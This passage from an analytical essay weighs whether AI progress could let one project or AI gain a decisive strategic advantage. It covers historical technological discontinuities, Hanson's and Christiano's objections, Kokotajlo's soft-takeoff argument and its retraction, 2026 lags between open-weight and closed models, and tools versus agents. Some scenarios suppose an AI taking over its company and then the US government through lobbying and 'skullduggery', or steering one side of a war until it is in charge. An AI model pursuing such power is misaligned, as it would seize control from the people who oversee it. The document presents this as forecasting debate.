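The *deployment scaling* argument is that software is easy to copy, so a laboratory that has trained one AGI can soon run a great many. AI Impacts thought this argument was confused, because copying can increase the effect of a jump in quality but can't create the jump. It compared AGI to a new audio player. Huge numbers of machines can install the player, but nothing dramatic happens because each of them already has one that is slightly worse. Likewise, a laboratory with enough computers to run a million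 copies of its new model could probably have run about a million copies of the previous one the day before.

Even if technical progress is smooth, its value might jump. Steadily improving boats may give islanders nothing new until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts called this the argument from *payoff thresholds* and answered it with a hypothetical example. Suppose that guns fire at 100 meters a second, and that a gun firing at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one firing at just under 500. Manufacturers would then accept nearly a hundred times the cost to produce it. If an ordinary gun gives one unit of value for one unit of cost and the new one gives 100 units for 95, the speed of guns jumps but value for money rises by only about 5%.

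This is a small-scale version of Christiano's economic argument, and it assumes that manufacturers can see the threshold coming. Grace had noticed the problem with this assumption in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015). A few years before the bomb, even most physicists didn't think such a weapon was possible, so nobody had considered the investment and decided against it. The reply also concerns value for money, whereas a takeover depends on power. An army whose guns are a hundred times as useful has a huge advantage in battle even if they cost 95 times as much.

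AI Impacts next considered why AGI in particular might cross a threshold, and one possible reason was *competition with humans*. People do nearly all the world's intellectual work, so AI that went from slightly worse than a person to slightly better could release a great deal of value at once. AI Impacts answered that people differ widely in skill and that machines overtake them at different tasks at different times, which should spread the change out. This is probably right about most of the change, but the last tasks to be automated may be an exception. If a person must still do a fixed 5% of every job, automation can raise that person's output at most twentyfold, however fast the machines are. Automating the last 5% removes that limit.

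Grace gave Filan figures on how long machines take to cross the range of human ability. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from amateur play to beating everyone, and programs for the video game *StarCraft* took about twenty. Clocks took roughly 3,000 years, by a tentative estimate, to go from matching the worst human timekeeper to beating the best. Image recognition may have taken only about three years. These are all narrow skills, and Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up with reasoning models suggests that old crossing times are a poor guide to new ones. Still, the figures show that machines don't necessarily cross the human range quickly.

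One of the remaining arguments came from the reading group. In its first week, Grace had pointed out in *Superintelligence Reading Group* that a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would be far better at many of them. The figure illustrating this point reappeared in the 2018 list. By the time cars can drive themselves safely, for example, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts replied that people usually borrow a machine's strong skills long before it can replace them, as drivers already do with navigation. It admitted that this doesn't work for every skill, since a human driver can't borrow a computer's speed.

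The list also covered the contrast between apes and humans, the effect of brain size, the large gap between the computing power needed to develop an AI and the power needed to run one, and the idea that a new kind of technology might start out at a high level. It included AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for several board games, as a possible recent jump that AI Impacts had not investigated.

AI Impacts concluded, "We aren't convinced by any of the arguments we've seen," but it called the matter an open question because many people who had studied it disagreed. Grace didn't find any of the arguments very compelling either, but because so many thoughtful people expected a local takeoff, she wrote that she was "probably missing things."

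### Counting jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed. In an example from its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend, since a surprising point in sparse or noisy data may mean very little.

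AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. Twenty of the trends contained a jump of at least ten years of progress, and fifteen contained one of at least a hundred. Sixty-three events caused these jumps, but most of the jumps were in trends too unclear to make them remarkable. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) describes the ten events that caused large and robust jumps.

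| Event | Measure | Years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
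| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

A rough calculation can check the figure for nuclear weapons. The power of an explosive relative to the same weight of TNT had risen from about 0.5 to about 2 in a thousand years, or one doubling every five centuries. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, a little over eleven further doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace. With more exact data, AI Impacts got about seven thousand years.

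The measured size of a jump depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. If explosives had been improving along a straight line, they would have gained 1.5 units in a thousand years, and the bomb would represent about three million years of progress. A different curve can also make a jump look smaller. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Christiano expects AI to follow a hyperbola too, so astonishingly fast progress might barely register as a discontinuity if AI Impacts measured it against that kind of curve.

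Nuclear weapons didn't clearly make explosions cheaper. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimated that TNT cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920, while the same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. This fits the gun argument, though the evidence is weak and the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb. As Grace noted, one nuclear weapon needs one plane, while the equivalent in small bombs needs many planes and crews, so the cost of delivering an attack may have fallen more abruptly.

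The first nonstop transatlantic flight is harder to explain with that argument, because it closely resembles the boat that reaches the next island. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes' speed didn't matter for the crossing until their range reached some 1,600 miles. By the time it did, in 1919, planes had been getting faster for sixteen years, and the first crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner's. Missiles followed the same pattern. An object thrown across the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots, so the first missile with enough range was bound to be much faster than the fastest planes.

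Grace observed that someone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted this jump. Smooth progress on one measure can therefore produce a large jump on another that people care about, without surprising experts. An AI that improved steadily at planning, for example, might similarly achieve little more in the world until it was reliable enough for long projects.

Other results favor AI Impacts' original view. Sixteen of the trends measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and they contained 32 of the 39 large jumps. Six trends measured something closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and they contained no large jumps. Progress thus looked smoother on measures closer to people's goals, though six trends is a small sample. AI Impacts also examined two trends in AI, chess ratings and image recognition, and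 neither had a jump of even ten years.

The project led Grace to conclude that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common." This weakens several of the replies in the 2018 list, which rely on jumps being rare. AI Impacts had reasoned that if cheap copying or uneven skills caused discontinuities, history would be full of them. However, none of the ten large, robust jumps seems to have come from cheap copying.

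### From historical jumps to a probability for AI

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends it examined, or 32%. It warned that this figure could at best inform an upper bound on the chance that a technology will jump, because it had gone looking for jumps. It had collected around ninety suggestions from friends, online questions, its bounty and searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and then picked promising cases with usable data.

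The same data also give two very different rates. The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which makes a jump in any given year look very unlikely. But such jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. The yearly figure is low partly because some trends include centuries in which very little happened. The 14% figure is more relevant to whether AI will pass some critical level during a jump, although AI Impacts' choice of cases inflates it too.

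Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to estimate more fairly how often technologies have discontinuities by starting from technologies that nobody had picked for having one. He took fifty from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the fifty technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives four in fifty, and rounded this to about 10%.

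Among technologies that do jump, Sempere found that the first big jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. That suggested a chance of about 1% a year for such technologies, and so about 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random. For AI, he raised the overall chance of a large, robust jump to 30%, and put the yearly chance at perhaps 2% if AI is a technology that jumps. He admitted that he hadn't made this adjustment in a principled way.

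A commenter who knew AI Impacts' procedure compared the two methods. AI Impacts had also studied eight of Sempere's fifty technologies. Of the seven that Sempere had not marked as doubtful, AI Impacts had confirmed jumps in three, all large and robust, so Sempere's guess of one third was about right. But some of his entries, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies, and a broad field could easily contain a jump even if jumps are rare. The commenter therefore thought 10% might be too high for a single technology, but allowed that AI might count as a broad field. Sempere checked his data and found that broad and narrow entries had big jumps equally often, at 24%. With so few cases, neither calculation is strong evidence. Together they suggest that a large jump in AI is unlikely, though a reasonably good argument that AI is special could make it a serious possibility.

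### Which kind of suddenness a takeover needs

Another commenter thought the exercise nearly useless, because with enough hindsight and enough variables almost anything can be made to look continuous, even the Industrial Revolution. The commenter thought it would be better to ask whether a change came too suddenly for other people to react. European shipbuilding may have progressed smoothly, for example, but it can't have seemed that way to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he hadn't explained jumps away like this. He had counted radar as discontinuous because it improved so fast that German submarines became much less effective, even though it went through several wartime versions.

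The two were partly talking about different things. *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* separates three senses of sudden progress:

- **A break in trend:** progress departs sharply from its earlier curve.
- **A fast rate:** the curve is steep, even if it has been steep for years.
- **A short calendar time:** only a few months or years pass before the decisive systems arrive.

AI Impacts measured one kind of break in trend, a jump in level. A sudden change of pace, such as the bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss, is another kind, and Grace found that the two often occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump.

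To take over, one project must get far ahead of its rivals and stay there until they can no longer stop it. A break in trend inside one laboratory, close to AGI, would produce such a lead directly. The same break ten years earlier would matter much less, because rivals would have time to copy it. A fast rate of progress can also be enough, since it turns an ordinary lead of a few months into an enormous difference in capability. A short calendar time doesn't by itself put one project ahead, but it leaves everyone else less time to notice and respond, and a company or government can probably keep a secret for a few months.

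A break in trend is therefore the most direct route to a takeover, but it isn't strictly necessary. Grace allowed for this in 2018, when she wrote that someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, though she thought it less likely. (Tom Adamczewski asked the following year which other arguments about AI risk depend on a jump.)

Measuring a jump in years of past progress can also understate its importance in a field that moves as quickly as AI. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, a commenter imagined a secret American project that had spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. The computing power behind the biggest AI systems had been growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold gap equaled slightly less than four years of progress. AI Impacts would not have counted it as even a moderate discontinuity, but it could have shifted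 the balance of power far more than the *Great Eastern*, which was centuries ahead of its time on one reading of the trend and lost money for years.

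## Distributed capability and whether one project could still dominate

Robin Hanson doubts that any project could get far enough ahead of its rivals to take over the world. When he read Bostrom's book in July 2014, he thought Bostrom had simply assumed the opposite.

### Thousands of modules

In "I Still Don't Get Foom", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many kinds of task. He expects machines to eventually become better than people at nearly all of them, and accepts that this may greatly speed up the world economy. But he finds it hard to believe in a "local explosion", in which a machine built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes from usually losing to a single person to being able to defeat everybody a few weeks later.

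Hanson's reason is that minds have many parts. Evolution filled the brain with useful modules, and most mental tasks need many of them at once. Programmers have been building libraries of software modules for seventy years, and much of their work is making new modules that resemble old ones but work in a slightly different setting. A system that innovates well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To out-innovate the world, it would need much better versions of them all, which he thinks is far more than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

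Hanson argues that some people would be cleverer than others at almost everything even if every module varied independently, because different tasks share modules. This is his reply to the objection that such a pattern implies a single underlying factor. If two tests each draw equally on 50 modules and have 25 in common, people's scores on them will have a correlation of 0.5 without any such factor.

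He also thinks Bostrom overlooks progress outside the project. In Bostrom's graph of a takeoff, one flat line marks the ability of a person with ordinary tools and another marks the ability of all humanity, while the project's curve rises steeply past both. But ordinary tools include all the other software on sale, so the lines can stay flat only if the project shares nothing and nobody else improves much. If better software makes it easier to write better software, that should help outsiders nearly as much as it helps the project. The project could isolate itself so that nobody built on its discoveries, but then it would lose the income from selling them. Katja Grace made a related point in the reading group that October: before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

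Hanson expects superintelligence to resemble industry, which took thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places. He imagines somebody in the year 1000 who has heard that a powerful thing called "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges himself an industry and threatens the town with it. One reader objected that sudden change often comes from reorganizing what already exists, citing the shipping container. But the container spread to ports everywhere, so the example fits Hanson's view at least as well.

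Hanson makes one exception, for emulations of human brains. An emulation that almost works isn't very useful, so he can see how the first working one might bring a sudden gain. He therefore accepts that a project could leap ahead if versions that almost worked were worthless, a condition Christiano and Yudkowsky later argued about.

His claim about modules has held up less well than his claim about rivals. He based part of it on his nine years as an AI researcher, ending around 1994, during which he never saw the choice of overall design make a huge difference. Today one training run can improve a language model at translation, programming and mathematics together, so something like a single place to improve an AI system does exist. But several companies train such models, so this doesn't by itself put one company ahead.

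### How lumpy research is

Hanson repeated the objection in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a society of emulated brains. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage, in which Hanson compares the local explosion to the plot of a super-villain comic book. This version of the scenario adds that the small team needn't win by innovation alone, because its AI could also become better than the rest of the world at stealing.

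He gives fifteen reasons to think the scenario unlikely. Several are about AI itself, such as that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware. Others are about brains, such as that people seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture. Sharing culture may work only above some threshold, so crossing it might not have required a much better brain. The most general reasons are that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses and that intelligence isn't vastly more productive in research than in other work. If that is right, even a very clever AI would need a lot of time, equipment and colleagues.

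The list is very compressed. A reader who had looked up the works Hanson cites complained that they give much weaker support for such confident claims than one would think, and Muehlhauser agreed. The point about culture can also count against Hanson, since Ngo later used a similar threshold to argue that minds may improve in jumps.

In March 2018 Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that the main reason he could see for expecting one AI to get far ahead was a belief that AI progress is unusually lumpy, so that a team that made one large advance might leave the others behind.

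Luck can give one team a larger relative lead when progress comes from a few big discoveries than when it comes from many small ones. Suppose ten equally good teams keep all their discoveries to themselves. If progress consists of 1,000 equal discoveries distributed among the teams at random, the luckiest team will find about 115, or 15% more than an equal share. If progress consists of ten big discoveries, the luckiest team will usually find two or three, when an equal share would be one.

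Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that discarded human knowledge of Go and played better than its predecessors, as evidence of lumpiness. Hanson answered that one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky wondered in a podcast what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending", and Hanson proposed a test.

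Hanson's test counts how often later papers cite a paper, since bigger advances should attract more citations. A paper in *Science* had found that most disciplines fall on the same curve if one divides each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year. So if AI research were much lumpier than other research, its citations should follow a different curve. Hanson expected them to follow the same one, but he hadn't checked the recent machine-learning papers.

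Hanson soon noticed a weakness in the test. Citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than on the size of the advance. If so, the curve would look the same in every field, because each has a best paper of the year, whether that paper reports a revolution or a slight improvement. Hanson thought this would be surprising, and suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

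A commenter raised the harder case of the atomic bomb. Many small improvements led to it, and none of them alone added to the size of the explosion, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Judged by citation counts, the field would have looked full of modest papers. Citation counts also cover only published ideas, and even a large idea gives its discoverer little lead once it is published. A company that quietly accumulated a thousand small secrets might get much further ahead without its lead showing up in citations.

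In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson acknowledged that AlphaGo was a lump, or single large advance, but said it was no bigger than others in seventy years of computing. He noted that the largest jumps in the best locomotives since about 1800 make up only a small part of their total improvement. He added that a big insight usually needs many small ones before it works, which makes progress smoother. His view could change if he saw large single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates.

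Hanson also applied lumpiness to timing. If human-level AI came in a single step, at random, with an average wait of two centuries, it would have a half-percent chance of arriving next year, which he thought high enough to justify preparing now. With smoother progress, an early surprise is much less likely. Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least a century. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, thought this explained a lot of his disagreement with people who wanted more work on AI risk. His estimate looks much too long in 2026, but that doesn't refute his claim about lumpiness, because a field can move quickly in small steps.

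*How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson's February 2019 post about Drexler's model of AI as a collection of services, considers whether a single system might end up doing a huge range of tasks because splitting them up would be inefficient. This could happen even if discoveries come in small pieces. Hanson compares the worry to Marx and Engels's prediction that a few giant firms would take over the economy. Economists who study firm size find that a firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main business and is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, so the giants Marx expected mostly didn't appear. Hanson suggests that people who fear giant AI firms should start by removing the rules and costs that favor large technology companies.

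The comparison with ordinary firms is less reassuring when one fixed cost makes up most of a firm's spending. If training a leading model is very expensive and serving another customer is cheap, the firm with the most customers can afford to train the best model.

### The ten-thousandfold gain

In his 2014 guest note for Grace's reading group, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. World output that year was roughly $80 trillion.

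| Gain in productivity | What the team's $1 billion is then worth | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | $1 trillion | Less than the world spent on its armed forces |
| 10,000-fold | $10 trillion | About an eighth of world output |
| 80,000-fold | $80 trillion | All of world output |

A 10,000-fold gain is a little over thirteen doublings. If every project follows the same exponential curve, the leader needs a lead of nearly nine years to be that far ahead when capability doubles every eight months, but only about three months when it doubles every week. Needing such a large advantage is therefore a serious obstacle in a slow takeoff but hardly an obstacle in the takeoff Bostrom had in mind.

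The gain a project needs also depends on its starting budget. A project that spends $100 billion needs only a hundredfold gain, or between six and seven doublings, to reach the same $10 trillion. The leading AI companies are now far larger than Christiano's imaginary team, so this part of the objection has weakened since 2014.

A member of the reading group replied that a project doesn't need half the world's output to dominate if it can control something decisive, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It could also steal wealth faster than the world created it, or make other people worse at cooperating, as the Italian mafia did when it ran businesses, controlled part of the police and undermined the rest.

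The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires were cited as a precedent, since a few hundred men had defeated millions. Others pointed out that the Spaniards had help from disease and large numbers of local rebels. Some years later Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented that an AI could have local allies too. He suggested that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

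Christiano answered that stealing works only for a project that is better at theft than the rest of the world. AI looked to him, from the outside, better suited to producing things than to war, which needs a lot of people and equipment. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to get away with robbing everyone else. He conceded that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but said he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

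Christiano found another route more realistic, in which the value of a resource changes abruptly. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. That is a 9,000-fold gain, almost the same as his original figure, and the company wouldn't have had to invent anything overnight. But it would happen only if the change were fast and investors hadn't expected it, since otherwise they would have bid up the company's price long before. Christiano therefore agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such change.

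One member of the reading group also suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945 by using its few atomic bombs on Soviet cities and quickly building more. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany a few years before. Even a sudden, enormous advance in explosives might not have been decisive for a country that already made up a large part of the world economy. Grace noted that a small group would have found it much harder to dominate.

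### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a project could win without a sudden jump. He accepts for the sake of argument that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a phrase he had heard from Christiano. Even then, he argues, there is at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI will be able to take over the world if it chooses to.

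Kokotajlo borrows the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another should score about 90% against them. He guesses that the Germany of 1939, sent back in time, would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He says he is no historian but feels fairly confident that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He writes that planes in a dogfight against planes thirty years older would be limited only by their ammunition.

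If history runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a thirty-year lead corresponds to a lead of between just under four months and three years. Leads of that length are common in technology. But a company doesn't have a country's army or factories, so a three-year lead wouldn't obviously put it in the position of a Germany thirty years ahead. Kokotajlo later returned to this difficulty.

Hanson asked how one project could innovate faster than everybody else combined. Kokotajlo answers that it doesn't have to. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leading project has 100 secret ones, and ten rivals have 80 secret ones each. The rivals have discovered far more between them, but each can use only 1,080 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. If each project innovates in proportion to the ideas it can use, the leader's advantage keeps growing.

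Such a project has to keep its secrets and cover its costs. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to increase only a little, because human institutions won't speed up as much as the technology does. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried to hoard its early industrial technology and failed, but he thinks an entire economy leaks far more than one laboratory. DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year.

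Kokotajlo considers a scenario plausible in which the leading companies "go quiet" early on, with huge investments or government money behind them. The first company is a year ahead of the second, but spying and sales cut that lead to six months midway through. Kokotajlo writes that six months would by then be equivalent to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he started from, it would be equivalent to 5 to 50 years. He needs a lead equivalent to thirty years, so history would have to move sixty times as fast as it did during the Industrial Revolution for six months to be enough. His scenario therefore works only in the upper part of his range, or with a longer lead.

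The ten rivals in the example could also pool their secrets, giving them 1,800 ideas to the leader's 1,100. Kokotajlo replies that AI research depends on a few clever people talking face to face, so pooling research would be harder than organizing a trade embargo. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a single project with a decisive advantage. This is true by definition, but people who worry about one project don't mean a coalition of most of the world's developers, as he partly admits.

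### Leads in ideas and leads in months

Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused two measures of a project's lead, the number of secret ideas it has and the time its rivals would need to catch up. Commenters had attacked the same step of his argument, but he says none had spotted this mistake.

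Suppose the whole field finds 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. Suppose also that it would need a thirty-year lead to dominate. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year, rivals can make up the 300 ideas in less than four months. The lead needed for domination also shrinks tenfold, to three years, so the leader still has only a tenth of what it needs.

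Kokotajlo illustrates this with two identical cars that speed up one after the other on the ramp to a highway. If one enters three seconds before the other, it stays three seconds ahead, even as the distance between them grows. This corresponds to every project relying on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if a wind blowing on both cars did 90% of the pushing. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century. Christiano had made a similar claim when he compared a 12-month lead in AI to a 30-year lead in aircraft.

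On these numbers, one project could still dominate, but it would need 3,000 secret ideas at either speed (thirty years at 100 a year, or three years at 1,000). To reach that total, a leader that starts with 300 secret ideas, makes a tenth of the field's discoveries and hides them all must keep its secrets while the field finds another 27,000 ideas.

| Pace of the field | Years of secrecy, leader finds 10% | Years of secrecy, leader finds 30% |
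|---|---|---|
| As before | 270 | 90 |
| 10 times as fast | 27 | 9 |
| 100 times as fast | 2.7 | 0.9 |

So speed helps the leader if leaks don't speed up too. No company can keep its research secret for 27 years, but it might manage one or two. A reader of the review made this point, and Kokotajlo agreed that it would matter somewhat but wasn't sure it would be enough. He thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in past accelerations. The table leaves out rediscovery, which works against the leader because rivals who work a hundred times as fast will also find the leader's secret ideas for themselves a hundred times as fast.

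Another reader said that the essay's main claim still held, since a slow takeoff could lead to a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed, but he thought his core argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, that some automatic force makes domination unlikely and is stronger the more widely the research is spread. He gave no new probability to replace the 30%.

Kokotajlo kept the historical analogy and described the conditions under which one project might still win. He thought it would probably be enough for a single corporation to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano had agreed in the earlier discussion that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, and objected only to the idea that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company's AI first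 taking over the company, which would then take over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than war. This addresses the problem that a company has no army, but it makes the argument depend on persuasion and politics, where a thirty-year lead in technology is hard even to define.

### Measured leads in late 2026

Researchers now measure some of these leads directly. The best evidence is the gap between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. That gap indicates how quickly an ability spreads beyond the company that had it first.

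Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag between the first publicly available closed model to reach a given open model's score and the day that open model's parameters became public. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, collects several such estimates. Epoch AI's figures for cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute reports its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?* compares benchmarks with public questions to benchmarks with secret ones.

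| Ability | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General, October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Public benchmarks, 2026 | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cyber, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
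| Cyber, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

These figures support Hanson's position. All the lags are under a year, and both Chinese and American companies develop open models. The 93-day lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, while the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. But the difference between public and private benchmark results suggests that the shortest estimates understate how far open models lag, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public tests.

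The leading closed laboratories are also close together. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that in October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same score of 53. Kimi scored 55, behind only another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

Kimi had trailed the top model by 3 points in October, but six weeks later, in early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. Over about the same period, Raschka's lag for Kimi rose from 64 days to 93 because 29 days had passed since the release. The lag depends on when closed models first reached Kimi's level and doesn't measure how far they have advanced since. The two measurements use different indexes, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap in capability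 seems to have grown about fourfold while the gap in time grew by less than half.

Unreleased models add a larger uncertainty, because all these comparisons use publicly available models. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a closed laboratory holds each model back for four months and an open developer publishes immediately, a measured lag of three months means a true lag of seven. The measured lag is correct if both hold their models back equally long. Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer to the truth, and a laboratory that had "gone quiet" in Kokotajlo's sense would look on these charts as if it had stopped improving.

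Anthropic has already withheld a model from general use, giving only a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with similar abilities had arrived within five months, including GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Withholding the model therefore delayed the spread of these abilities by a few months. However, Anthropic was unusually open about the model. It had announced what the model could do, so rivals knew the goal was reachable, whereas a project that wanted to dominate would have reason to keep its model's abilities secret.

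Releasing a model can help competitors more directly, because they can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether Chinese and open-model companies could keep up with the frontier this way. To the extent that they do, today's short lags depend on the leaders' decision to sell their best models. A company that stopped selling them would lose the revenue Hanson mentioned, but it would also stop giving rivals new answers to train on.

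### What three months are worth

A lag of 93 days doesn't sound like world domination, but like any lead it is worth more the faster capability doubles.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage of a 93-day lead |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times |
| month | 8 times |
| week | about 10,000 times |

With a doubling every week, the three-month lag that Raschka measured would amount to the 10,000-fold gain that Christiano thought unlikely in 2014. Progress has been nowhere near that fast. But the lag could stay at three months right up to a takeover, so anyone who tracked only the lag would see no warning.

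Whether a three-month lead would stay at three months depends on whether developers speed up their research with their own AI or with AI that anyone can buy. Suppose a laboratory's own AI doubles the speed of its research once the AI reaches a certain level, and a rival reaches the same level three months later. The rival remains three months behind, but that gap now represents twice as much progress. If they all buy the same AI instead, they accelerate at the same time, and the leader's existing advantage soon shrinks to a few weeks because rivals can make the same progress faster.

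Bostrom's crossover affects the gap between competitors in a way the growth formula doesn't show. While most improvement comes from published work, common suppliers and tools that anyone can buy, faster progress tends to shorten the lag between competitors. After the crossover, when a company's private AI does most of the research that improves it, this effect weakens. The lags measured in 2026 come from a period when the best models were mostly for sale within months, so they are good evidence about shared progress but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a leading laboratory kept its best research AI to itself.

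## Drexler's AI services in place of a single agent

A company with a three-month lead in AI has a powerful product, which in Bostrom's scenario is itself the danger because it is a unitary agent. People had doubted that advanced AI would take this form since before *Superintelligence* came out. Drexler built this doubt into his model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

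### Tools, oracles and genies

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky complained that the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but isn't trying to maximize anything.

*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which tools and agents both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then explains the result to a person, including the likely intermediate effects and other high-scoring actions, whereas an agent simply carries out the best action. Suppose somebody asks an AI to prevent human suffering and it finds two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures all diseases. If the AI is a tool, a person can see both plans and reject the one that kills everybody.

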